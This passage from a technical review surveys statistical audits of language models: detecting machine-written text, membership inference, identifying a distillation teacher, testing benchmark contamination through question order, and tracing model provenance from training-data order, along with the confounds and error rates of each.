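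*Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Chen and Khisti, 2025) represents both roles with collections of text. The method sorts token surprisals into levels and measures how often each level follows another. It then compares the pattern in the suspect text with those in known human and machine texts. The auditor still needs a model to compute the surprisals, but that model no longer has to resemble the generator.

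In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) always use the small model GPT-Neo and measure how much a text's perplexity rises when its sentences are shuffled. They argue that this signal doesn't depend on which model wrote the text. Cui and colleagues tested their own adaptation of the method at a target false-positive rate of 0.1%. It caught 12% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged 26 of the 7,521 human ones, more than three times the target rate.

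### A reference that trained on the disputed document

In membership inference, training the reference model on the disputed document weakens or cancels the evidence. Suppose the audited model trained on two copies and the reference on one, and both responded like the model in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. The average difference would be only 0.040 − 0.023 = 0.017 nats per token. If each had trained on one copy, the difference would be zero, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the company had not used the document.

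A reference model older than the document cannot have trained on it, but it also lacks the related documents that the audited model trained on. This is why the older checkpoint in Banaei and colleagues' experiment did much worse than a model trained on the same data as the audited model, minus the inserted documents. Outside an experiment, only the developer could build that second reference. LiRA avoids this choice, but it requires training many reference models.

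### Which model's answers did a student learn from?

An older checkpoint works much better for questions about a whole source of training data. Developers often train a student model on answers written by a stronger teacher model. This practice, called distillation, can violate the terms under which companies sell access to their models. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether an auditor can identify a student's teacher. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had posed a similar question for image models, without a reference checkpoint.

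The auditor gives the same prompts to every candidate teacher and scores their answers under the student $S$ and an earlier checkpoint $R$ of the same model. For teacher $T_k$ and prompt $x_i$, the score is:

$$f_{k,i} = L\left(T_k(x_i) \mid x_i; R\right) - L\left(T_k(x_i) \mid x_i; S\right)$$

$L$ is the mean surprisal of the answer's tokens, given the prompt. A high score means the student's later training made this teacher's style of answer more predictable. The auditor chooses the teacher with the highest average score. An alternative rule sorts each teacher's scores, compares the teachers rank by rank, and chooses the one that scores highest at the most ranks. The published accuracy uses whichever rule did better. The method needs token probabilities from the student and the reference, but only text from the teachers.

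To test the method on known cases, Rawat and colleagues trained four small models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on answers from three teachers, using two sets of mostly mathematical prompts. This produced 24 students, and they kept the 19 that had improved on their starting models. Most students trained on about 1,000 answers. The auditor chose from four candidates, the three teachers and Gemma-3-27B, using prompts that the student had not trained on.

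| True teacher | Students | Raw likelihood | zlib | Min-K% | With the earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 28.6% | 100% | 28.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so noise alone doesn't explain the scores of zero. Raw likelihood consistently favored another teacher whose answers were easier to predict. Subtracting the earlier checkpoint's surprisal removed that advantage. The method also worked when the auditor used programming prompts instead of mathematics. For one small Qwen model, it identified each of the three teachers after the student had trained on just 32 answers.

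This is far better than membership inference on single documents because the auditor is asking a different question. The answers the auditor scores were never in the student's training data, but training on one teacher's answers makes that teacher's other answers more predictable too, and the auditor can average this effect over many prompts. The auditor uses this spillover as evidence that the student trained on that teacher's answers, whereas Banaei and colleagues had to use the reference to remove the same kind of spillover to unseen documents.

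The method also picked the correct teacher from ten candidates for each of seven public models whose training details were largely unknown. DeepSeek had distilled six of them from its reasoning model R1, and other researchers had trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's responses. When Rawat and colleagues removed R1's reasoning and scored only its final answers, accuracy fell to zero. Many companies hide their models' reasoning or show only a summary, so an auditor could easily fail to identify one of those models as a teacher.

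The choice of reference mattered most when teacher and student came from different families. Rawat and colleagues tested four reference models on students that started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With a Llama model as the teacher, all four gave 100% accuracy. With GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher, the two instruction-tuned references still gave 100%, but the two base models gave 0%. With a base model as the reference, the score probably also includes the effect of the student's earlier instruction tuning, which can be larger than the effect of distillation.

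An auditor who doesn't know whether any candidate was the teacher needs a cut-off for how far the leading candidate must be ahead of the runner-up. The best cut-off for the 19 students gave the correct verdict 85.5% of the time on those students but only 53.6% of the time on the seven public models. With cut-offs set on the other students, the full test detected all 12 students of the two reasoning models but only one of the seven students of Llama. When the auditor set the cut-off without any of a teacher's students and then removed that teacher from the candidates, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

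All of these experiments assume a single teacher and fine-tuning on its answers as the last stage of training. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model the method would identify as the teacher if one wrote the answers and another rewrote them. Unusual instructions can also reduce the method's accuracy, which fell to 50% when a special template changed the Llama teacher's style. Adding examples of the student's writing to the prompts raised it to 75%.

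The study also covers models whose teachers are unknown. With an earlier preview of the Qwen team's QwQ-32B as the reference, R1's answers best fit the changes in QwQ-32B. Rawat and colleagues treat this result as preliminary because the candidate models may have learned from one another.

GPT-OSS has no suitable earlier checkpoint, and the alternatives illustrate the trade-off between a close reference and a clean one. OpenAI's o1 uses unusual Unicode characters in its answers. The researchers replaced these characters with plain codes and measured how much the answers' surprisal under GPT-OSS-120B rose, after subtracting the reference model's surprisal. A large increase suggests that GPT-OSS-120B was trained on similar text. The increase was 0.83 nats per token with the old GPT-2 XL as the reference and 0.32 with GPT-OSS-20B.

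The difference of 0.51 necessarily equals the increase for GPT-OSS-20B when GPT-2 XL is its reference. The two GPT-OSS models may share a habit from o1, in which case using GPT-OSS-20B as the reference removes most of the evidence. GPT-2 XL may also handle these characters differently, in which case using it as the reference overstates the evidence. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the numbers alone.

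### Different tokenizers

GPT-2 XL and GPT-OSS also split text into tokens differently, which makes their per-token averages hard to compare. If two models each give a 400-character passage a total surprisal of 200 nats, but one tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, the averages are 2.0 and 2.5 nats per token. This difference of 0.5 comes entirely from tokenization, yet it is more than 20 times the average effect of training on a document once in Banaei and colleagues' experiment.

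Auditors can avoid this error by comparing totals or by dividing both totals by the number of characters. Even then the comparison is approximate, because most vocabularies allow several ways to split a text into tokens and teacher forcing scores only one. Min-K% has a further problem, because the least probable 20% of tokens can cover different parts of the text in each model.

Some scores can't be repaired this way. The baselines in Binoculars and two-model Fast-DetectGPT combine both models' probabilities for each possible token. If the vocabularies differ, many tokens in one have no counterpart in the other, so Cui and colleagues require the two models to share a tokenizer. This limits most scoring pairs to models from the same family.

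### Checks before trusting a reference

An auditor should first decide what the reference is for, because that determines whether a closer model is better. An identity test needs the exact release that the provider names. For the other audits, the release date and any published training data show whether the reference could have trained on the disputed document, the benchmark or the candidate teachers' answers. If the reference is too recent to rule this out, it can still support a positive finding, but a negative finding is weak evidence.

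If the score compares the reference model with the audited model, the two should also have the same tokenizer and be at the same stage of training. A published cut-off applies only to the models used to set it. For example, the Binoculars cut-off of 0.901 applies only to the Falcon-7B pair.

Besides setting a new cut-off, the auditor has to measure power on known cases, using the same kind of text as the text being audited and generators that people currently use. Cui and colleagues set a new cut-off for the Gemma pair and still caught almost nothing. A distillation audit should also include a trial in which the true teacher is not among the candidates.

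The auditor should choose the reference before scoring the disputed text. Trying five references and keeping a positive result from any of them could raise a 5% false positive rate to as much as 25%. A second reference, also chosen in advance, is still worth running. If the two disagree and the known cases give no reason to prefer either, the auditor should report both results and leave the question open.

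## What else moves the score?

Even with a suitable reference model, a text can have low surprisal because a machine wrote it, because the scoring model trained on it, because its genre is formulaic, or because a file conversion repeated some of its sentences. Each audit looks for one of these causes, and the others can produce false positives.

### Human or machine, seen or unseen

The table shows what low surprisal can mean when a single model scores the text, either as a detector's reference model or as the audited model in a membership test.

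| Author | The scoring model did not train on the text | The scoring model trained on the text |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The text is conventional, simple or repetitive. A detector and a membership test can both be wrong. | Training may have made the text more probable. The membership test is right and the detector is wrong. |
| A machine | The generator chose probable words. The detector is right and the membership test is wrong. | Both are right, but the score does not show how much each cause contributed. |

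Training on many copies of a text can lower its surprisal by an amount similar to the gap between human and machine writing. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, scored Czech news articles with the small open model Llama 3.2 1B. Human articles averaged 2.82 nats per token and GPT-4o's averaged 1.89, a gap of 0.93. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, training on 32 copies of a paper lowered its surprisal by about 0.73 nats per token. The models and languages differ, so this is only a rough comparison, but a human article with many copies online could look almost as predictable as a machine-written one.

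An identity test counts high surprisal as evidence against the claimed model, so it has different false positives. An honest service that adds a human-written legal notice or a web quotation to its responses could return tokens to which the claimed model assigns low probability. Hidden prompts and unusual serving settings can also raise surprisal.

### Machine text as a substitute for unseen human text

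Naseh and Mireshghallah tested whether membership scores misclassify machine-written text as training data. They audited GPT-Neo 2.7B, using human-written members and non-members from the Wikipedia and arXiv sections of MIMIR. They kept the members but replaced each non-member with a machine-written continuation of its first 30 tokens, up to 200 tokens long. A working membership test should still rank the real training documents as more likely members.

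The table gives AUROCs for Wikipedia.

| Author of the non-members | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Reference score | zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Pythia | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

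With text generated by Llama 3.1, the AUROC of the loss score fell from 0.66 to 0.20. In four out of five random pairs, the score ranked the machine text as more likely to be training data than a document GPT-Neo had trained on. The AUROC of Min-K%++ fell to 0.02 on GPT-Neo's own text, so the reversed score would detect that text with an AUROC of 0.98.

The zlib score's AUROC never fell below 0.5, which Naseh and Mireshghallah describe as resilience. But it rose above the human baseline with every generator. The members were the same, so the score had not become better at finding traces of training. They don't identify the cause, but machine text tends to compress well, which makes its score more typical of a non-member. The score would probably separate unseen human documents from machine text too. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variance, it would rank unseen human documents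 as more like training data than Llama 2's text, with an AUROC of about 0.92.

A benchmark audit with a synthetic comparison set can therefore miss contamination or report contamination that isn't there. With the loss score, machine text can look more familiar than contaminated items, which hides the contamination. With zlib, clean items can look more familiar than machine text, which produces a false positive. The reference score can cause the same error. On arXiv papers, its AUROC rose from 0.66 with human-written non-members to between 0.76 and 0.92 with text from four of the five generators.

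Zhao and colleagues' two-classifier correction addresses both errors only if the text-only classifier already captures all the information about machine authorship in the membership scores.

### Famous human texts

Binoculars can misclassify famous human texts as machine-written. Hans and colleagues ran it on 11 such texts, and three scored below 0.901, the cut-off for machine text. The US Constitution scored lowest, at 0.76. Modern language models have largely memorized it, so its words are even less surprising than the model's baseline would predict.

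Hans and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the score, which measures how likely a similar language model is to produce the text. They consider such a flag acceptable for some purposes, such as checking for plagiarism, but not for removing machine text from a training set. By contrast, Binoculars gave random strings of tokens an average score of about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human writing, so it confidently classified them as human.

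Training exposure may also affect the scores of less famous texts. Chen and Khisti scored human answers that were too new for GPT2-Large to have trained on. The probabilities were slightly smoother, and so more typical of machine text, under the newer Qwen-2-0.5B-Instruct than under GPT2-Large. Their detector was also slightly more accurate with GPT2-Large. The models differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that exposure made the human texts look more machine-like.

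### Line breaks and repeated sentences

The way a text is stored can also affect the verdict. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined collections of scientific writing used to test detectors. In two collections of arXiv abstracts, the human texts kept the line breaks of their source files and had a median line length of 76 characters, while the median for the machine texts was about 480. In one of the collections, checking only for a double space distinguished human from machine texts with 99% accuracy.

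The researchers then gave machine-written abstracts the line lengths, spacing, quotation marks and dashes of human ones, without changing a word. They tested three public detectors that had not trained on these collections. The most sensitive to the change was a RoBERTa classifier trained on ChatGPT answers. Before the edit, it caught only 32% to 44% of the machine-written abstracts in three arXiv sets. The new formatting reversed 42% to 58% of those correct decisions, after subtracting the effect of a control edit that used machine-style formatting. The paper's abstract gives 20% to 27%, but in the results those figures are the average drop in the detector's score, on a scale from 0 to 1. RADAR, a detector trained to resist paraphrasing, showed almost no average change in score.

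These detectors don't compute likelihood scores, but line breaks can affect those scores too, because a language model has to predict every line break its tokenizer keeps. Some tokenizers discard line breaks, so the same file can cause a problem with one model and not another. Converting all texts to one format helps. When Voznyuk and Grabovoy did this before training RoBERTa on arXiv abstracts, its average F1 on four collections without formatting differences rose from 0.33 to 0.65. An F1 of 0.33 is the result of giving every text the same label.

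In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) measured how editing 60 Russian documents changed their mean surprisal. Adding spelling errors changed it by a median of 0.12 nats per token, more than five times the average effect of training on a document once in Banaei and colleagues' experiment. Replacing letters with look-alikes changed it by 0.02, and replacing dashes changed it by 0.002. Removing headings had a median effect of zero, but Kirichenko had already stripped headings and lists from the text used for scoring.

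Repeating sentences had the largest effect, at 0.44 nats per token. Before cleaning, 97 of the 837 human documents in the Russian collection contained repeated sentences, many because of faulty text extraction, while none of the 1,079 machine documents did. One affected news article had a mean surprisal of 0.89, compared with a median of 3.09 for the collection, so a detector based on surprisal would treat it as strongly machine-like. Repetition had the opposite effect on Kirichenko's trained classifier. Every decision it reversed went from machine to human, because only the human texts in the training data contained repeated sentences.

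### Register and editing

Formal writing follows conventions that make it easier to predict. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) tested whether detection scores rank formal human writing as more machine-like than informal human writing. An AUROC of 0.5 means no bias, and higher values mean a bias against formal writing.

| Score | AUROC, formal against informal human text |
|---|---|
| LogRank | 0.91 |
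| Share of tokens that were the model's first choice | 0.87 |
| Mean surprisal | 0.68 |
| Binoculars | 0.45 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.33 |

Comparing a text with its expected surprisal thus removes the bias against formal writing, but with Fast-DetectGPT it introduced a bias against informal writing. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.33 means that it ranked the informal text as more machine-like in two out of three pairs. Smirnov attributes the bias against formal writing to a missing denominator: a raw likelihood isn't divided by the text's probability in human writing, as the ideal ratio is. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT don't estimate that probability either. They use the expected surprisal as a baseline instead, which also tends to be lower for conventional prose.

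In Kirichenko's Russian collection, a trained classifier wrongly flagged a median of 6.6% of scientific texts, 3.4% of translations and 1.3% of edited news, compared with 3.8% of all human texts. These differences can't be attributed to formality, translation or editing, because all the texts labeled formal were scientific, all the edited texts were news, and the translations came from a single source. The study also did not compare any text before and after a person edited or translated it.

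Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, made that comparison for editing. They ran 13 detectors on 135,389 English manuscripts by non-native writers, before and after professional human editing. The editing company allowed AI tools only for catching mechanical errors. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate from 25.2% to 31.6%. The same edits lowered the rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%.

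The rates mean little because Park and colleagues rescaled very different scores and applied a cut-off of 0.5 to all of them. The direction of the changes is more informative. Heavier editing moved mean log-likelihood further toward the machine side, with a rank correlation of 0.29. For Fast-DetectGPT the correlation was only 0.03, so the shift barely depended on the amount of editing.

### Non-native writers

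The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English exam essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays as AI-written, compared with 5.1% of the Americans'. Asking ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the Chinese students' essays reduced their rate to 11.6%, as Schnell recounts in *Who Wrote This?* (2026). Asking it to simplify the American essays made the detectors flag more of them, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a thesis that includes the study.

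Liang and colleagues linked the false positives to limited vocabulary, which makes text easier to predict. Grammar errors have the opposite effect, and which effect is larger may depend on the language. Al Ali and colleagues rescored the English essays with Llama 3.2 1B and found the same pattern, with mean surprisal of 2.50 nats per token for the Chinese students and 2.99 for the Americans. In Czech, however, essays by 450 learners averaged 3.48, compared with 3.19 for 450 essays by native-speaking pupils. Al Ali and colleagues suggest that grammar errors outweigh limited vocabulary in Czech because its word forms are more complex.

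Correcting a learner's text can make it look more like machine writing, possibly because correction removes the surprising errors but leaves the simple vocabulary. In Smirnov's tests of a trained detector, grammar correction raised the machine score of non-native essays by 0.15 to 0.21, about three times the increase for fluent native writing.

Other tests since 2023 have given mixed results:

- Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a forum for English learners, both before and after grammar correction, as Hans and colleagues report.
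- A study of graduate admission essays found no disadvantage for non-native writers when researchers built detectors for that exam, according to Schnell.
- The detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).
- Stowe and colleagues tested 16 systems in 2026 and found that essays by English learners received the machine label more often, according to Kirichenko.

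The 61.3% figure comes from testing 2023 detectors on one small set of essays, so it is not a general error rate for non-native writers. However, the newer results do not show that the problem has disappeared.

### Which corrections help?

| Source of error | What helps | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable subject or register | Subtract the expected surprisal, and set the cut-off on the same kind of text | The baseline can favor a different kind of writing |
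| A detector's reference model has memorized a human text | Search for earlier copies, or use a reference model older than the text | No language model is older than the US Constitution |
| Machine text in a membership test | Subtract the surprisal under a model that did not train on the text | The audited model may have written the text |
| Line breaks and repeated sentences | Clean the suspect and comparison texts in the same way | The texts may still differ in wording or difficulty, as benchmark splits often do |
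| Professional editing | Compare the text with the author's earlier drafts | The drafts may not exist |

A reference model that did not train on a text can sometimes help show whether the text has low surprisal because the audited model trained on it or because a machine wrote it. Ordinary machine text should have low surprisal under both the audited model and the reference model. Naseh and Mireshghallah's Wikipedia results partly support this. The reference score's AUROC was 0.61 when humans wrote the non-members, 0.59 when Llama 3.1 wrote them, and 0.61 when GPT-3.5 did. But it fell to 0.06 with GPT-Neo's own text, which is especially probable under GPT-Neo whether or not the model trained on it.

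Some confounds remain however many models an auditor uses. If a chatbot recites the US Constitution word for word, every score calculated from the text alone will be the same as for the human original. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs other evidence, such as a dated copy or a record of how the author wrote the text.

The bias against formal writing may also be hard to remove from trained detectors. Smirnov tried six kinds of correction, and none removed it without making the detector worse at recognizing unfamiliar generators or harming another group of writers. One detector, when set to catch 90% of the output from generators it had not seen, also flagged 69% of formal human texts from other collections. Across public detectors, Smirnov reports a correlation of −0.85 between fairness to formal writers and accuracy on new generators, but this excludes 20 detectors that did badly on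 both measures, which would make the trade-off look stronger than it is.

No single kind of human writing can serve as the baseline for everyone, either. Schnell points out that a mathematician proving a lemma, a child taking an exam and a scientist writing in a second language have different writing habits. A cut-off that rarely flags one of them may often flag another.

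## When can an audit state its own error rate?

To state a false positive rate, an auditor has to know what scores a test gives when the null hypothesis is true. Most audits estimate this null distribution from stand-ins. Machine-text detectors set their cut-offs with a sample of human writing, membership tests use documents the model has not seen, and *API-TAIL* uses simulated honest services. The stated rate holds only for cases that resemble the stand-ins. An unusually formal writer or an unlisted server setting can raise the true rate without the auditor knowing.

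In a few audits, someone made a random choice before the model was trained. If the null hypothesis is true, the model is independent of that choice, so the auditor can calculate the null distribution from the choice's known probabilities, without using reference models.

### The model that outsiders cannot train

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that ordinary membership tests can never state their error rate for a commercial model. Suppose a developer collects a dataset $D$ that includes the document $x$, then tosses a coin to decide whether to remove $x$ before training. For a score $T$ that flags values in a region $S$, the false positive rate is:

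$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D \setminus \{x\})}\left[T(f, x) \in S\right]$$

The document is fixed, and the probability is over the models $f$ that training without it could produce. In a laboratory, researchers can estimate this probability with LiRA by training many such models. An outsider knows neither $D$ nor the training procedure, lacks the resources to repeat the training, and has only one model to examine.

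Auditors therefore usually run the test on documents the model is known not to have seen and measure the share it flags instead. This holds the model fixed and varies the document. Suppose half of the models trained without $x$ have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other unseen document. A test that flags losses below 0.5 has a false positive rate of 50% for $x$, but an auditor who tried it on the other documents would report 0%. Unseen documents also tend to be newer than the disputed one and so differ in subject and vocabulary.

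Comparing documents from just before and just after the model's training cutoff reduces that difference, but it only works for documents published in that short period. Documents from just before the cutoff may also be missing from the training data. For example, the developer of a model with a February 2023 cutoff might have downloaded its scientific papers a year earlier. Recent documents have also had less time to spread across the web, so the model is less likely to have memorized them.

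Using an author's unpublished drafts, as Maini and colleagues suggest, has a different problem, because other web pages discuss a book once it is published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the real text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. An auditor using the drafts would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on the novels.

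An accused company could make a similar point by showing a judge how often the auditor's method wrongly flags unseen examples that closely resemble a training example. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that attacks often make this error.

The argument applies only to outsiders, because a developer can train the missing model. Banaei and colleagues came close to doing so. They chose at random which document of each pair to insert, so their null distribution came from that random choice. Membership scores can still have value as evidence, but an outsider cannot attach a reliable error rate to them.

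### A string chosen by lot

A publisher can make the random choice in advance. Before posting an article, it draws a string at random from a large set $\mathcal{X}$, such as all nine-digit numbers, and hides it in the page's code. Once the model is available, the auditor ranks the strings in the set by the model's loss. If the test flags the model when the published string is among the $k$ with the lowest loss, then:

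$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

Only $k$ strings can rank among a fixed model's $k$ best. If the model has no connection with the published string, a random draw from the set of possible strings $\mathcal{X}$ picks one of those $k$ with probability at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. This bound holds for every model, so nobody has to train another one. With a billion possible strings, a test that flags any rank in the best 1,000 has a false positive rate of at most one in a million. Some strings, such as 123-456-789, are easy to predict even if the model never saw them, but the bound already includes the chance of drawing one.

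The string must be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it and it doesn't influence other pages. The method can't be used on articles that are already online. The bound covers only false positives. The audit could still miss a string that appeared once in a huge training set, because its loss may have barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is a watermark. The publisher uses a random key to divide the vocabulary in two and writes with more tokens from one half. A model trained on enough of this text assigns those tokens higher probability. They cite successful detection when 5% of the training text was watermarked, but few publishers supply that much of a large web corpus.

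The other method is to get the model to reproduce a long passage from a short prompt. They estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Nobody can count the plausible continuations, so the rate is an informed judgment, though a very persuasive one when the passage is long and unusual. Widely quoted passages are weaker evidence, because the model could have learned them from the quotations.

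### The order of a benchmark's questions

Many benchmarks already contain a random choice. If the creator shuffled the questions before publishing them, a model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer the published order. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test. The auditor computes the log-likelihood of the whole file in its published order and in $m$ random orders. The p-value is:

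$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random orders more probable than the published one}\}}{m + 1}$$

This p-value can't fall below $1/(m+1)$, so very strong evidence would take an enormous amount of computing. A second version of the test divides the file into blocks of consecutive questions. In each block, it subtracts the average log-likelihood of the shuffled orders from that of the published order, then uses a t-test to check whether the mean difference across blocks is above zero. Its p-values can be far smaller, but its guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples.

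To measure the power of both versions, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten test sets of 500 to 1,533 questions, which they had shuffled themselves.

| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-value, whole file | p-value, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or lower |
| 50 | 3 | 0.009 | about 10⁻³⁸ |
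| 100 | 1 | 0.009 | about 10⁻³⁸ |

In a second experiment, the test did not detect files with a single copy, detected some with two copies, and became fairly reliable at about four.

They then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the science questions of ARC-Easy, which is borderline significant given nearly 40 tests. Mistral-7B's p-value on GSM8K was 0.51, although Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that its score on that benchmark was inflated by 8 points. Both results can be right, because a model that trained on paraphrases, or on the same questions in another order, would pass the order test.

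The guarantee fails if the published order was not random. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's files were not in random order, and excluded those that the test flagged for models that could not have seen them. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of multilingual benchmarks, reports far more contamination with the same test. At a cut-off of 0.001, the test flagged every model except the base version of Gemma. One of the benchmarks, XQuAD, asks several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, even a model that has never seen it can predict the published order more easily than a shuffled one. Running the test on a model that cannot have trained on the file would help to show whether contamination or a non-random order explains the result.

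Benchmark creators can remove the doubt by shuffling their questions once and announcing that they did so, as Oren and colleagues recommend.

### The order of the training data

Developers make a much larger random choice when they shuffle their training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the shuffled order to test whether one model is derived from another. A palimpsest is a parchment that keeps traces of erased writing. Language models similarly retain traces of all their training data, with the strongest traces left by the most recent examples. A fine-tuned copy inherits this pattern, so it should assign slightly higher probability to sequences from late in the original training run than to those from early in the run.

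The developer of the original model takes a random sample of $n$ training sequences and computes their log-likelihoods under the suspect model. The test statistic $\rho_s$ is the Spearman correlation between these log-likelihoods and the positions of the sequences in the training run. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the run. Under it, the correlation is zero apart from chance, and the following quantity has a known distribution, Student's t with $n-2$ degrees of freedom:

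$$t = \rho_s\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-\rho_s^2}}$$

In most cases the correlation was only 0.001 to 0.1. With 10,000 sequences, a correlation of 0.01 gives a t of 1, which is not statistically significant. With a million sequences, the same correlation gives a t of 10 and a p-value of around 10⁻²³.

Subtracting each sequence's log-likelihood under an independent reference model reduced the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten. The best reference models had trained on almost the same data in a different order. A poor reference model reduces statistical power, but it cannot cause false positives as long as it is independent of the original training run.

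Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 public models that other developers had fine-tuned from Pythia or OLMo models. All but six had p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower. Four of the exceptions were derived from Pythia 1.4B, the smallest model in the study. Fine-tuning had damaged three of those four, raising their loss on the original training data to between 4.5 and 5.6, compared with about 3 for the base model. The two OLMo exceptions still had p-values below 10⁻⁴.

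The traces can also survive much further training. OLMo 7B trained on another 544 billion tokens after its first pass over the data, yet testing for the order of that first pass still gave a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. In the same test, a Pythia model that researchers often use to study training appeared to have been trained on a different version of the Pile from the one in its documentation (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

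The order of the training data is more reliable evidence of descent than a comparison of two models' outputs. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own derivative. Two developers who shuffle their data independently, however, will not produce the same order.

The test needs three kinds of access:

- **The original training sequences and their order.** The developer has these, but an outside auditor usually doesn't. A developer who wants outside verification without publishing everything could disclose the order of one part, such as the Wikipedia articles.
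- **The suspect model's log-likelihoods for those sequences.** If the service returns only text, the auditor can estimate them from its predictions. One query per prediction was enough to obtain low p-values.
- **Confirmation that the developer shuffled the data.** If training had several phases, shuffling within one phase is enough to test that phase.

The problem is harder when the auditor has a text but no access to the model that wrote it. One method counts how many eight-token sequences the text shares with each batch of training data, then correlates the counts with the order of the batches. On text from a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and 0.0003 with 19 million, so the method needs far more text than a single essay contains.

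The other method repeats the last part of training several times with the data in new random orders. The developer then compares the text's likelihood under the original model with its likelihood under the retrained copies. For tiny models trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from only 320 tokens. These p-values are approximate because they assume the scores follow a normal distribution.

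This second method avoids the bias against formal or non-native writers, because human authors know nothing about the order of a model's training data. Even very predictable human prose should fit the original model no better than it fits the reshuffled copies. But the method can only detect text from one named model and its close derivatives, and it lost power when the derivative had been fine-tuned on just 1% of the amount of data used in the original run.

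### How many items does an audit need?

A test can have a valid false positive rate and still be too weak to find anything. Shihab and colleagues calculated how much contamination an audit can detect. Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of a benchmark's items was in the training data, and that the auditor scores $m$ independent items. Clean items have scores with distribution $P_0$, and seen items have scores with distribution $P_1$. The separability $\rho$ measures how different the two are:

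$$\rho^2 = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\left(\frac{P_1(Y)}{P_0(Y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The likelihood ratio for one item, which compares partial contamination with none, is $1 + \alpha(P_1/P_0 - 1)$. On clean items its average is 1 and the average of its square is $1 + \alpha^2\rho^2$. For $m$ independent items, the second figure is raised to the power $m$, which leads to a limit on any test with false positive rate $\tau$:

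$$\text{power} \le \tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2\rho^2)^m - 1}$$

The product $\alpha\rho\sqrt{m}$ therefore limits how powerful a test can be. When it is close to zero, no test can do much better than flagging benchmarks at random. For example, with 10% exposure, a separability of 0.3 and 100 items, a test with a 5% false positive rate cannot have more than about 20% power.

Auditors rarely know $\rho$, but they can estimate the efficacy $e$ of a particular score. This is the difference between the average scores of seen and clean items, divided by the standard deviation for clean items, and it is never larger than $\rho$. For 80% power at a 5% false positive rate, the approximate number of items needed is:

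$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{\alpha e}\right)^2$$

If the scores are normally distributed, an efficacy of 0.3 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.58, which is typical of the better membership scores on pretraining data. At that efficacy, an audit needs about 6,900 items to detect that 10% of them were exposed. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 items, so an audit of it could detect exposure only above about 23%. Halving the exposed fraction quadruples the number of items needed.

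The table gives the smallest exposed fraction that an audit can detect with 80% power.

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
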